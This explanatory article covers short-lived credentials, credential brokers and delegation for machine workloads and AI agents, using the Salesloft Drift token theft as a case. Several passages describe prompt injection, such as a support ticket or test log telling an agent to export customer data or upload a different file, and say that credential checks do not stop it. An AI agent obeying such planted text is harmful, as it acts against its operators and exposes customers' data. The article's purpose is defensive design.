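# Just-in-time and time-bounded access for machine workloads and AI agents: issuing, ending and recording short-lived credentials

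## Why machine credentials are given time limits

Just-in-time access gives software permission to use a database, a cloud account or another service when a task needs it, and removes that permission soon afterwards. The usual alternative is standing access, which is permission that exists whether or not a task needs it. In a just-in-time system, a credential broker stands between the software and the service. The broker checks which program is requesting access, applies a policy, issues a short-lived credential (or uses one on the program's behalf) and records the decision. These records form an audit trail of which programs requested, received, used and lost access, and why.

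Suppose a shop runs a reporting job every night at two o'clock. The job connects to the sales database, reads the table of orders, adds up the day's takings and emails the total to a manager. The job is a workload, which means running software that acts under its own identity, with no person at the keyboard. To get into the database, it presents a credential, which is data that proves its identity or its right to do something. This job uses a password, but other workloads might use a key, a token or a certificate. The password is a bearer credential, meaning that it works for anyone who has a copy, so the database has no way to distinguish the reporting job from a stranger who has obtained the password.

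How much a thief gains from the credential depends on its scope and lifetime. Its scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. A hurried administrator might let the job read and change everything, when a careful one would let it read only the orders table. The credential's lifetime is the time between issue and expiry, and an ordinary database password often never expires.

A nightly reporting job usually gets permanent database access without anyone deciding that it should. An engineer creates a password for the first test run and pastes it into a configuration file. The file is later copied to a backup, then to a test server, and perhaps into a support ticket. If the job needs the database for five minutes a night, the password still works for the rest of the day. People tend to leave the password alone because changing it requires finding every copy, and missing one breaks the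 job.

A leaked access key can stay useful to a thief for years. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes intruders who entered a victim's systems in late 2025 with access keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Investigators suspect that the keys first leaked in 2022, in a security incident at a password management provider. In the cloud intrusions Google's responders handled in the second half of 2025, intruders got in with stolen credentials, human and machine, in 21% of cases, and through compromised relationships with outside suppliers in another 21%. These figures come from one company's caseload, so they are weak evidence of how often such thefts happen overall.

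### The Salesloft Drift theft

The August 2025 theft involved both problems, a compromised supplier and long-lived credentials. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. The sales software firm Salesloft bought it in 2024. To be useful, Drift has to pass what it learns to a company's other systems, especially Salesforce, where many firms keep their customer records and support cases. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations* reported that Drift's integration guide listed 58 outside tools.

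These connections used OAuth, a standard that lets a customer authorize one application to act inside another without sharing a password. The application typically receives an access token, which it presents with each request, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The access token may last minutes or hours, but if the refresh token lasts indefinitely, the application effectively has standing access.

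Intruders had reached Salesloft's account on the code-hosting service GitHub as early as March, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. From there they got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens that customers had granted. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 August and at least 18 August. The intruders exported accounts, user lists and support cases in bulk, then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. They also took tokens for other services, including Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI (Krebs on Security, 2025), and Google confirmed that they had read email in a very small number of Workspace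 accounts.

A Google analyst spoke of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations" in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". By the following month, nearly 40 companies, more than 20 of them security vendors, had said publicly that the campaign had affected them. Google's figure is best read as the number of organisations exposed, since the intruders did not necessarily take data from every organisation whose token they held.

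The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed timeline of any victim. An intruder logged into its Salesforce system with the stolen Drift credential at 22:14 on 12 August and spent parts of the next two days counting records, studying how support cases worked and checking how many requests the system allowed. After almost 48 hours of inactivity, the intruder returned and on 17 August exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the export. Salesloft cut off Drift's Salesforce connections on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned that it was a victim on 23 August. Its staff found 104 Cloudflare access tokens in the stolen text, which customers had apparently pasted into support conversations, and replaced them all. They saw no sign of misuse.

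Default settings are part of the reason the tokens still worked. Salesforce's older guide *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App* gives the default policy for refresh tokens as valid until someone revokes them, that is, cancels them before any expiry. The setting each Drift customer had chosen is not public. Salesforce's command-line tool came with tokens set never to expire, although Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected App Securely* recommends at most 90 days for a refresh token and 15 minutes for an access token.

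Other companies had stopped using Drift but had not yet removed its access. The security company Zscaler stopped using it in July, for unrelated reasons, but left its token active until the end of August to be sure that nothing still depended on it. When the warning came, Zscaler revoked the token at once, "even though it didn't really matter by that point", its security chief told CyberScoop. According to SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident*, the firm was already a former customer but still had to disconnect Drift from its Salesforce records.

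The tokens were also bearer credentials, which mattered at least as much as their age. The intruders also targeted the identity company Okta. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the theft failed because the company's Salesforce system accepted Drift's token only from a fixed set of network addresses, and the intruders connected from somewhere else. Okta also recommends binding a token cryptographically to the program that requested it, so that a copy is useless on another machine. Okta sells such technology, so its recommendation calls for some caution, but the blocked attempts are evidence for the address restriction.

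The incident makes a good case against standing access but a weaker one for short lifetimes alone. A 15-minute access token would not have hindered an intruder who also held the refresh token, and Cloudflare's export could have run several times in those 15 minutes. An intruder still in Drift's token store could presumably have collected fresh tokens as they arrived. A time limit would plausibly have helped with leftover connections that nobody was using.

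Salesforce's later rules for its partners' applications, set out in *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps*, gave partners until 11 May 2026 to replace the refresh token each time they use it, let an idle one lapse after 30 days, and accept refresh requests only from listed addresses. The idle limit would have expired Zscaler's token before the thefts began only if Drift had last exchanged that token by about 9 July. From late October 2025, intruders also stole Salesforce tokens from another supplier, Gainsight. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) puts the number of organisations exposed at over 200.

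### Where time-limited authority came from

Authority that expires on its own is a much older idea than these incidents. Kerberos, a login system from MIT's Project Athena in the 1980s, served people at shared workstations on a campus network where others could listen in. A user typed a password once, and the workstation used it to unlock a ticket from a central server. The workstation then discarded the password and used the ticket to obtain others for files, printing and mail. The password never crossed the network. But someone could still steal a ticket and its key, particularly from a machine whose user had walked away, so every ticket carried an expiry time. Steiner, Neuman and Schiller wrote in 1988 that the main ticket lasted eight hours, roughly a working day. They recognized that a longer lifetime would give a thief more time to use a stolen ticket, while a shorter one would make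 the user retype the password more often.

A credential with a time limit expires even if no revocation message or check gets through. Cary Gray and David Cheriton's 1989 paper on leases proposed time limits for a similar reason in a network file system. Client machines in such a system keep local copies of files, and the server must not let one client change a file while another still relies on the old copy. The server can ask every client holding a copy to approve each change, but if one of them has crashed, the change could wait forever. Gray and Cheriton had the server grant each copy for a fixed term, called a lease. If a client stops responding, the server waits for the lease to expire and then proceeds without having to contact anyone, provided that the clocks on both sides keep reasonably good time.

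The problem of forgotten passwords recurred in cloud computing. Programs on rented servers had to call the provider's storage and database services, so their owners put long-lived keys on the servers, often inside the disk image from which every later copy would start. Amazon introduced temporary credentials through its Security Token Service in 2011, and in 2012 it let a virtual machine take on a role. The platform gives the machine a short-lived key through a local address and supplies another before the first expires. This limits what a thief can do with a copied key, and it gets the key onto the machine without an engineer having to handle it or paste it into a file.

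### What an AI agent changes

An AI agent is a workload in which a language model repeatedly chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. Suppose the shop's manager sees that the nightly total has fallen and asks an agent to find out why. Depending on what it finds, the agent might query the orders table, read last week's support tickets, look up a supplier's delivery notices, draft an email or do something else entirely. An administrator could write down the reporting job's scope in advance because it ran the same query every night, but nobody can list everything the agent will need before it starts. In a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST ask industry how to set the least privilege an agent needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".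 If the scope is too narrow, the agent has to stop partway through the task and request more access, but a scope broad enough to avoid this recreates the problem of the over-broad password.

The tickets are a problem too, because strangers wrote them. One could contain a line telling any AI system that reads it to export the customer table and send it to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an email inbox is both something the agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions. The paper treats prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which the agent acts on outside text with the authority of the person who set the task. The attacker doesn't need to steal a credential,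 because the agent already holds a valid one and presents it from the right machine, within its lifetime. The address restriction that protected Okta would therefore not stop the attack.

Agents also hand work to other agents. The manager's agent might start one sub-agent to read tickets and another to query the database. The authority for each action then passes along a delegation chain, the sequence of people, agents and services between the original request and the action. Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents can bring their own hidden instructions, memories and credentials, so that the authority they act with no longer matches what the person delegated. If every sub-agent receives a copy of the first agent's token, the database cannot distinguish between them, and the sub-agent that reads strangers' tickets can do everything that the one running queries can.

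The end of an agent's task is also harder to predict. The reporting job exits after five minutes, and a Kerberos user goes home at the end of the day, but an agent can keep working after the manager has closed the browser, wait until morning for a supplier's reply, and resume. Its access therefore can't simply be tied to the session that launched it. A credential that lasts an hour may expire in the middle of useful work, while one renewed automatically for as long as the agent runs can become standing access again if nobody notices that the agent is still running.

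Few people who build these systems would defend the reporting job's permanent password. They disagree about whether a short-lived credential should simply expire or be revoked as soon as conditions change, and about whether a person should decide each request or a policy written beforehand should. Some also argue that the agent should never hold the credential, and that a broker should call the service on its behalf.

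## How a credential broker issues access, step by step

A platform typically first checks what a workload is and where it runs, which engineers call attestation, and then signs a short identity document describing it. The workload sends this document to a credential broker with a request. The broker checks both against a trust policy, which defines the credentials each identity may obtain and under what conditions. If the policy allows the request, the broker exchanges the identity document for a credential or creates a new credential, then delivers it to the workload and writes a log entry.

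Suppose the shop with the nightly report also publishes an app. Its developers use a build service, which compiles and tests each new version in a temporary job. In that job, an AI agent called the release agent reads the test results, writes release notes and uploads the finished file to one path in S3, Amazon's file storage service. The agent only needs to write that one file once. The older way to give it access was to save a permanent AWS key in the build service's settings.

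### Getting a first credential

The release job must prove its identity to get a credential, but programs usually prove their identity by presenting a credential. This is called the bootstrap problem. Giving the job a password for the broker would not solve it, because someone would have to store that password, copy it into the job and change it from time to time, as they did with the old key.

The platform that started a job can identify it to outside services, so nobody has to put a secret into the job beforehand. A build service has a record of whose code it is compiling and which branch the code came from, and a cloud provider has a record of which virtual machine it booted and for which customer. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, that describes how platforms use this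 information. The platform verifies the job's environment and signs a credential describing it, and outside services check the signature against the platform's public key.

Ideally, this first credential only establishes identity and carries no authority to act. The release job's identity document, for example, can only be used to request another credential, and S3 would refuse it. But the credential that a virtual machine gets from its cloud provider often gives direct access to the provider's own services. In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, a workload's token may give access to the interface that controls the whole cluster. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho recommend a separate credential for each destination, because an outside service that receives a token also valid at the platform could use it to impersonate the workload there. Even a document that grants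 no access by itself is worth stealing, because a thief who copies it before it expires can exchange it for the same credential the job would get.

Platforms differ in how much evidence they require. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) describes a range of arrangements. In the simplest, the platform installs a finished credential when it creates the workload. In the most demanding, the workload or its host produces attestation evidence, and a separate verifier evaluates it before any credential is issued. For the release job, attestation amounts to the build service confirming its own records, so an intruder who controlled that service could sign an identity document for any job, and the broker would have no basis for rejecting it.

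### Exchanging an identity for cloud access

The build service writes the job's identity document as a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short text of named fields, or claims, with a signature attached. For a fictional build service at ci.example.com, the decoded claims might read:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://ci.example.com",
  "sub": "repo:shop/app:branch:main",
  "aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "iat": 1796119200,
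  "exp": 1796119500
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the build service that signed the token. The subject (`sub`) is the job, which runs code from the main branch of the shop's app. The audience (`aud`) is the service that should accept the token, here Amazon's Security Token Service, which acts as the broker. The last two claims give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, so this token is valid from 10:00 to 10:05 UTC on 1 December 2026.

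The job sends the token to Amazon and requests a role, which is an AWS identity with a set of permissions. The shop's administrator has created a role for uploads and attached this trust policy to it:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": {
      "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:oidc-provider/ci.example.com"
    },
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
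    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "ci.example.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
        "ci.example.com:sub": "repo:shop/app:branch:main"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The `Principal` entry specifies the only issuer whose tokens are accepted, and the `Action` entry allows an outside identity token to be exchanged for the role. Amazon checks the token's signature and expiry, then compares its audience and subject with the two conditions. `StringEquals` requires an exact match, so Amazon refuses the role to a job from any other branch.

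The subject condition is the most important one because the build service signs tokens for all its customers. Without it, a stranger could open an account there, run a job and obtain the shop's role. A condition that accepted any branch would let unreviewed code obtain the role. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho warn that a team may protect its main branch and trust it with outside access, but this protection does not restrict that access if the service granting it ignores the branch. They also ask platforms to put enough information in the subject claim for policies to rely on it alone, without using each vendor's extra fields.

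The role is still broader than the task. It allows uploads anywhere in the shop's release storage, because the administrator didn't want to create a new role for each version. The request can therefore include a session policy, which narrows the role for one session:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:PutObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-releases/app/2.4.1/app.zip"
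  }]
}
```

The session gets only the permissions that appear in both the role and the session policy, in this case permission to write one file. The request also sets a lifetime of 900 seconds, the shortest Amazon offers for such a session, although the upload takes a few seconds. Without a specified lifetime, the session would last an hour. Amazon returns a temporary key that expires at 10:15.

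The lifetimes of the identity token and the key add up. The 900-second limit applies only to the job's own request, so a thief who copies the identity token can make a separate request without it. If the thief exchanged the token just before 10:05 and gave no lifetime, the key would last until almost 11:05. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft on platforms that host AI agents, applies the same sum to retired agents. After the platform stops signing identity tokens for an agent, the agent's access can continue for the remaining life of its last token plus the life of any credential obtained with that token.

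In this arrangement, the program making the request also decides whether to include a session policy. If the release agent can call Amazon directly, a hostile line in a test log could lead it to repeat the request without one and receive the role's full permissions for an hour. The administrator could limit each role to a single path, but would then have many roles to maintain. Alternatively, a separate broker can make the request. The trust policy then allows only the broker to assume the role, the job's identity token names the broker as its audience, and the broker writes the session policy. *Decoupling Identity from Access* (2025) proposes a broker of this kind for build systems. It checks the workload's identity, consults a separate policy engine such as OPA or Cedar, and issues a narrow, short-lived credential only if the policy's conditions are met.

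The credential then has to reach the program that will use it. Platforms commonly write it to a file, serve it from an address that only the local machine can reach, or set it as an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. Environment variables are the most likely to leak, because monitoring and debugging tools routinely copy them elsewhere, and Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's draft forbids them wherever the platform offers another way. If the credential is served from a local address, an attacker who can choose which address a web application fetches may get it to fetch the credential. The risk is greater with an AI agent that can run arbitrary commands, since it can read files and call local addresses by design. This is one reason some designers would keep the credential inside the broker.

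Finally, the broker records the grant. Salowey and colleagues want identity and token services to log each credential they issue and validate, but to omit or hash secrets such as tokens and passwords, because a log of working tokens would be a target for attackers.

### Attesting a process with SPIRE

If the shop ran the release job on its own servers, it would need its own system to prove the job's identity. SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying workloads, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server, which signs identities, and a helper program on each machine, called the SPIRE agent (not an AI agent).

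The process has two stages. In node attestation, the helper proves to the server which machine it is on, using a plugin suited to the environment. On a rented virtual machine, for instance, the evidence might be a statement signed by the cloud provider. The server then issues the helper its own identity. Workload attestation happens when the release job starts and connects to the helper through a local socket, within the machine. The job presents nothing to prove its identity. According to SecureW2's vendor guide *Workload Identity*, the helper queries the operating system about the job's user account, Kubernetes labels or container image fingerprint. It compares the answers with registration entries that an administrator wrote earlier. An entry might link the user account `release` and a particular image to the identity `spiffe://shop.example/release-agent`. If everything matches, the job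 receives its identity document.

That document can be a JWT or an X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use to prove who they are. The certificates last an hour by default, and the helper replaces them without the workload's involvement. *workload identity in a hurry* (2026), an engineer's introduction, says this happens at the halfway point, after 30 minutes. It also describes a leaked certificate as useful to an attacker for minutes, which slightly understates the risk at the default setting, because a thief who copied the current certificate and its private key would normally have between 30 and 60 minutes left to use them. JWTs can have shorter lifetimes, and the sample in Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's draft lasts five minutes.

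The security of these steps depends on how finely the helper can distinguish one process from another. If the registration entry identified only the machine, any program on it could claim the release agent's identity. Checking the user account is better, but an AI agent typically starts other programs under its own account. SPIRE could not then distinguish a script that the agent downloads and runs from the agent's upload tool, unless the operator had separated them with different accounts or containers. SPIRE's server reference lists audit logging as off by default, so operators who want a record of these events may need to enable it.

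A token can also stay valid longer than an operator expects. The sample Kubernetes token in Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's draft expires exactly 365 days after issue, but its `warnafter` claim is set to about an hour after issue. Kubernetes extends some tokens this way so that older programs, which read their token once and never reload it, keep working. A program should have fetched a new token by the `warnafter` time, but the old one remains valid for the rest of the year.

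### Creating a database account for each request

Cloud federation and SPIRE work only if the destination can check a signed token or certificate, but many databases use a username and password instead. For these databases, Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing and issuing secrets, creates a new account for each request. Vault calls this a dynamic secret.

Say the release agent also has to add a row to the shop's table of published versions. An administrator has given Vault a privileged database account and written a template for the accounts it may create. For the PostgreSQL database, the template could be:

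```sql
CREATE ROLE "{{name}}" WITH LOGIN PASSWORD '{{password}}'
  VALID UNTIL '{{expiration}}';
GRANT INSERT ON published_versions TO "{{name}}";
```

The job logs in to Vault with its signed identity token. Vault checks the claims much as Amazon did, and uses its own policy to decide whether this identity may use the template. It then fills in a random name and password, runs the commands on the database, and returns the login with a lease. The lease has an identifier and a duration, and the job can ask to renew it up to a maximum that the administrator sets. When the lease ends, Vault connects to the database again and deletes the account.

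Creating a fresh account for each request also makes database activity easier to trace. When the reporting job used a shared password, the database's log showed the same username for every connection. With separate accounts, an investigator can match a username in the log to one lease, and that lease to one requester.

Vault has to hold a database account powerful enough to create others, so an intruder who took over Vault could create accounts too. Vault also has to reach the database to delete an expired account, whereas a signed token carries its own end date, which any service can check. PostgreSQL's `VALID UNTIL` clause is a partial backstop, because it blocks new password logins after the set time but doesn't close open connections. Dynamic accounts aren't necessarily short-lived, either. If the administrator sets no duration, Vault applies its usual system default of 768 hours (32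 days).

### Passing authority along a chain

So far the release job has acted on its own behalf. When a person delegates authority through a chain of agents that share one token, the service can't tell the person and the agents apart.

Under RFC 8693, the IETF's standard for token exchange, a program sends a token service a subject token, which represents the party whose authority it wants to use. It can also send an actor token, which represents the party that will do the work, and specify the destination and the scope. The token service applies its policy and returns a new token. Amazon's exchange works on the same principle but uses Amazon's own request format.

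If a release manager asked the release agent to publish the app, and the release agent passed the upload to a second agent, the final token could contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.shop.example",
  "sub": "release-manager@shop.example",
  "aud": "https://uploads.shop.example",
  "scope": "releases:write",
  "exp": 1796120100,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/upload-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/release-agent" }
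  }
}
```

The subject is still the manager. The outer `act` claim identifies the agent now making the request, and the nested one identifies the agent before it. RFC 8693 calls this delegation. With impersonation, the new token has no actor claim and identifies only the manager, so the service can't tell from it that an agent made the request. Delegation is better for the audit trail because the manager didn't personally upload anything.

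The standard requires a service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors in the chain are listed only for information. So if the shop wanted to block uploads whenever an agent that reads strangers' support tickets had taken part, the token service would have to enforce that rule before issuing the token.

A token can also leak after it reaches a service. The upload service may consist of several smaller programs, one to receive the file, another to scan it and another to store it. If each passes the original access token to the next, any of them could leak it through a log or a crash report, and a thief could use it for a different upload. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the receiving program exchange the access token for a transaction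 token, which contains a unique identifier for the transaction and details such as the file path here or the amount in a payment. The smaller programs pass this token among themselves, but it doesn't work as an access token, for another transaction, or for the same one with altered details.

### Tying a credential to its holder

Most of these tokens are still bearer credentials, and Amazon's temporary key is one in practice. A program signs each request with the secret part of the key and never sends that part over the network, but anyone who copies the complete key can sign requests from another machine until it expires.

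With proof of possession, a thief can't use a stolen token without the matching private key. The workload creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The issuer puts the public key, or a fingerprint of it, into the token. For each request, the workload must produce a signature with the private key, and the service checks it against the public key. Proof of possession would have helped in the Drift theft, where intruders took tokens from a supplier's store, if the private keys had been somewhere the intruders couldn't reach.

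A workload can prove that it holds its key when it opens a connection. In mutual TLS, a version of the encryption that protects websites, both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching keys. SPIRE's certificates are usually used this way. But company networks often route traffic through proxies that end one encrypted connection and begin another, so the service receives the proxy's proof and not the workload's. The workload can instead sign the message itself. Kasselman and colleagues describe a proof token that the workload signs for a particular request. It contains the intended audience, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the identity token it accompanies. The hash prevents a thief from attaching the proof token to a different identity. The proof token can also include a hash of the transaction token.

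Message signatures remain valid through proxies, but someone who captures a signed message might send it again, so a service needs to reject identifiers it has already seen and proofs that are too old. Neither method protects a workload that an intruder already controls, because the intruder can make it sign anything. Nor does either method protect against an instruction hidden in a test log, because the release agent would follow it using its own private key and every signature would be valid.

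### Treating agents as workloads

A draft by Kasselman and colleagues combines these pieces into a conceptual model for AI agents, called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The IETF's workload identity working group, WIMSE, adopted the July 2026 draft and by 9 September had replaced it with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The original draft remains in the IETF's archive. It is a work in progress, and its six authors work for companies with a commercial interest in the subject: AWS, OpenAI, Okta, Zscaler, Ping Identity and Defakto Security.

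The draft's central claim is that an agent is a workload, so it needs an identifier and credentials like any other software. In the minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (June 2026), Pieter Kasselman complains about a tendency to invent new "AI" protocols when "AI is software". IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from inside the project, describes the problem as "an assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards.

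AIMS is a stack in which each layer depends on the ones below. The bottom layer is the identifier, and every agent has exactly one. The next layer is credentials, which must have an explicit expiry and should be short-lived, followed by the means of supplying and renewing them. Authentication and authorization come next, then monitoring. Policy and compliance run alongside the whole stack. The draft calls fixed API keys an "antipattern", in part because they carry no identity.

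In AIMS, the system can reassess an agent's "posture" each time it issues or renews a credential, meaning the software the agent is running, where it is running, and any available hardware evidence or configuration data. The result may affect whether the agent gets a credential, what kind it gets and how long it lasts. If the operator has configured useful checks, an hour-long certificate renewed every 30 minutes lets the operator recheck the agent at each renewal.

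The draft also says the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials or those for its tools. The surrounding program should attach them to requests, so that a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them. The model can still have the program send a harmful request.

This model doesn't suit some agents well. Carleton, who works at Anthropic but writes that the draft doesn't represent the company, describes platforms where employees create agents for particular channels, code repositories or projects. The person who creates an agent usually has no authority to arrange its credentials at other services, so all the company's agents end up sharing one credential, and the service can't distinguish one agent's actions from another's. The draft proposes that an administrator at each service approve the platform once. The service then accepts each new agent when it first appears,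 with permissions based on properties that the platform asserts, such as the agent's group or role. The draft's sample identity token lasts five minutes, and the draft prohibits refresh tokens, the long-lived kind involved in the Drift theft. One drawback is that anyone who can change an agent's role on the platform can also change what the agent may do at every service that relies on that role.

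Attestation reveals less about what an agent will do than about what an ordinary workload will do. It can establish that a job started from an approved image, and for the nightly report that is nearly the same as knowing what the job will do. But the release agent can run from the same approved image on two consecutive days and behave differently because a test log contains different text. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), which proposes a stricter broker, makes the general point that workload identity verifies who is running but not what the workload intends to do, or whether that is safe. Attestation is still useful for agents, but it leaves more for the authorization step to do.

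### What a scope leaves out

Authorization usually relies on a scope, typically a short label such as "read files". The agent investigating the shop's falling sales might need that scope to open last week's delivery notices, but the same scope would also let it open the payroll spreadsheet. The label doesn't specify which files are relevant to the question, how many the agent should need, or what it may do with their contents. An agent with the "read files" and "send email" scopes could email the customer list to a stranger without exceeding either one.

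A narrower scope helps, but even the release agent's session policy, which allows only one action on one file, permits more than the task requires. The task was to publish version 2.4.1 once, from the reviewed code. Under the policy, the agent could also upload a different program to that path or replace the file ten times before 10:15. An administrator could close some of these gaps, for instance by having the storage service refuse to overwrite files or check a fingerprint of the finished build. But each rule has to come from someone who knows what the task involves, and nobody fully knows that in advance for an open-ended investigation.

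AIMS calls the task the agent's Mission, which is usually expressed in ordinary language. In the draft's design, a planning step translates the Mission into the resources and permissions the agent will request, but the method is out of scope. That is reasonable for a document about existing standards, but it leaves out the hardest part of applying least privilege to agents. If a language model does the translating, any text that influences the model can also influence the permissions it requests.

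Surapani and colleagues would move the decision closer to the action by checking authority at each tool call. Their review of 89 sources, chosen from about 180 candidates, arranges the parties in five layers: the person, the organization operating the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tools. It also separates two questions that a credential check tends to merge: who passed authority to whom, and where the information behind the request came from. Suppose a test log contains a line instructing the release agent to upload a different file. The chain of authority from the manager to the agent is intact, so a check of the chain alone would allow the upload. Tracing the information would show that the instruction came from the log, which is not an authorized source of instructions.

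The review describes its underlying principles as old, and its contribution is to apply them together. It identifies two main unsolved problems, which are enforcement while the agent is running and aggregation, where individually permitted actions can add up to something nobody would have permitted. For example, an agent that can read a customer's record to answer a complaint could read every customer's record one at a time, which amounts to an export. A broker that evaluates each request separately won't detect this unless it also counts the requests.

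*Sovereign Execution Broker* ties each credential to a signed "action contract" for a single transaction. For the release agent, the contract might specify the upload, the path and the file's fingerprint, and the credential would work only for that upload. This would prevent the repeated uploads that the 900-second key allows. It would prevent the wrong upload only if the contract itself were right, so this protection depends heavily on who or what checks the contract before signing.

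The standards bodies have not settled how to do this. In early September 2026, the IETF's WIMSE mailing list had a busy thread on binding authorized calls to "specific tool-call arguments", such as the path in an upload (IETF, 2026). A signature over the arguments would stop a proxy from changing the path on the way to S3, but it would still be valid if the agent had chosen the wrong path to begin with.

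## The view that credentials should simply expire

The simplest way to end a workload's access is to let its credential expire. In their draft on agent identity, Kasselman and colleagues describe short lifetimes as "an alternative to explicit revocation mechanisms". If the shop wants to stop its release agent, an administrator changes the trust policy and the broker refuses the agent's next renewal. The agent's current credential expires a little later, and nobody has to contact the storage service or the database.

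This works because a service can check a signed token by itself, using a stored copy of the issuer's public key and a reasonably accurate clock. The main alternative is an opaque token, a random string that the service cannot interpret and must check with the issuer. This lets the issuer refuse access at any time, but the service then depends on the issuer for every request. With signed tokens, each service can read the names of the user and the agent. The draft allows both types but prefers opaque tokens where operators want to limit what services can see.

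Expiry also works when nobody has noticed a theft. Someone has to discover the theft before they can revoke the credential, and in the Drift case Cloudflare found out 11 days after the intruder first logged in. A one-hour credential would have expired long before then, unless the intruder could renew it.

Each renewal is also a new decision, and a broker that renews a certificate every 30 minutes makes 48 of them a day. Besides rechecking the agent's software, the broker can refuse to renew if the project has closed or the manager who set the task has left the company. But it has to look these things up, or it will keep renewing a forgotten agent's certificate indefinitely. Operators can prevent this by making renewal depend on something that changes, such as an open support ticket, or by setting a final date after which someone must request access again.

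### The precedent of web certificates

Issuers of website certificates have tried both revocation and expiry on a very large scale. These certificates used to last a year or two. If a thief copied a site's private key, the issuer had to revoke the certificate and every browser had to receive notice of the revocation.

Issuers first published revocation lists, which are signed files of revoked serial numbers. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, examines a list of 1,562 entries from the nonprofit issuer Let's Encrypt. The next update was due nine days later, so a browser relying on a stored copy could accept a revoked certificate for up to that long. Downloading whole lists also delayed web pages, so issuers set up online services that checked one certificate at a time. In early 2025 Let's Encrypt was handling 340 billion of these requests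 a month. The requests could reveal people's browsing history to the issuer, according to *SC-63*, a background paper for a later rule change. Many programs also carried on if they got no response, so an attacker on the network could defeat the check by blocking it. Chrome stopped making these online checks in 2012.

In 1998, Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, argued in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* that most systems could do without the lists. He reasoned that whoever accepts an outdated certificate suffers the loss, so the accepting party should decide how recent the evidence of validity must be. An electronic lock on a sensitive room might require proof of employment less than a day old, which a weekly revocation list can't provide. Rivest wanted the certificate's holder to fetch the fresh evidence, and thought its simplest form was a newly issued certificate. An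 issuer could then promise unconditionally that a certificate was "good until the expiration date."

Modern short-lived tokens follow only part of this plan. The issuer usually chooses the lifetime, whereas Rivest would have let the service decide how recent a credential must be. A service can still apply Rivest's rule by checking the time of issue in a signed token. A payment service, for example, could refuse tokens more than a minute old while a document store accepted the same tokens for their full five minutes. Rivest proposed abolishing revocation lists but kept a separate way to report stolen keys. Holders would register their keys with an agency that collected reports of theft, and would obtain a dated "certificate of health" from it when a service wanted one.

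Google's Adam Langley, whom APNIC quotes, made a simpler proposal for the web about 15 years ago. Certificates would last a few days, and "If you want to 'revoke' a certificate, just stop renewing it." *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) of the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, changed the industry's rules to permit this. Issuers voted 28 to 1 in favour, and all three browser makers that voted supported it. An issuer must normally revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that someone has stolen its key. The ballot removed this duty for certificates lasting ten days or less, a limit that fell to seven days on 15 March 2026. Browsers could already rely on a stored status answer for up to ten days, so an unrevoked ten-day certificate was no worse than a longer one with an old answer attached.

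The same reasoning now appears in an internet standard, RFC 9608. In *NoRevAvail for Public Key Certificates*, Housley (2024) calls revoking a short-lived authentication certificate "unnecessary and pointless", because the certificate expires before anyone could detect a theft, report it and distribute the news. The standard defines a marker that makes software skip the revocation check. Housley warns issuers not to put the marker in certificates that last too long, because a thief could then use a stolen key until the certificate expires. The only remedy would be to revoke the issuer's own certificate, which would affect all its customers.

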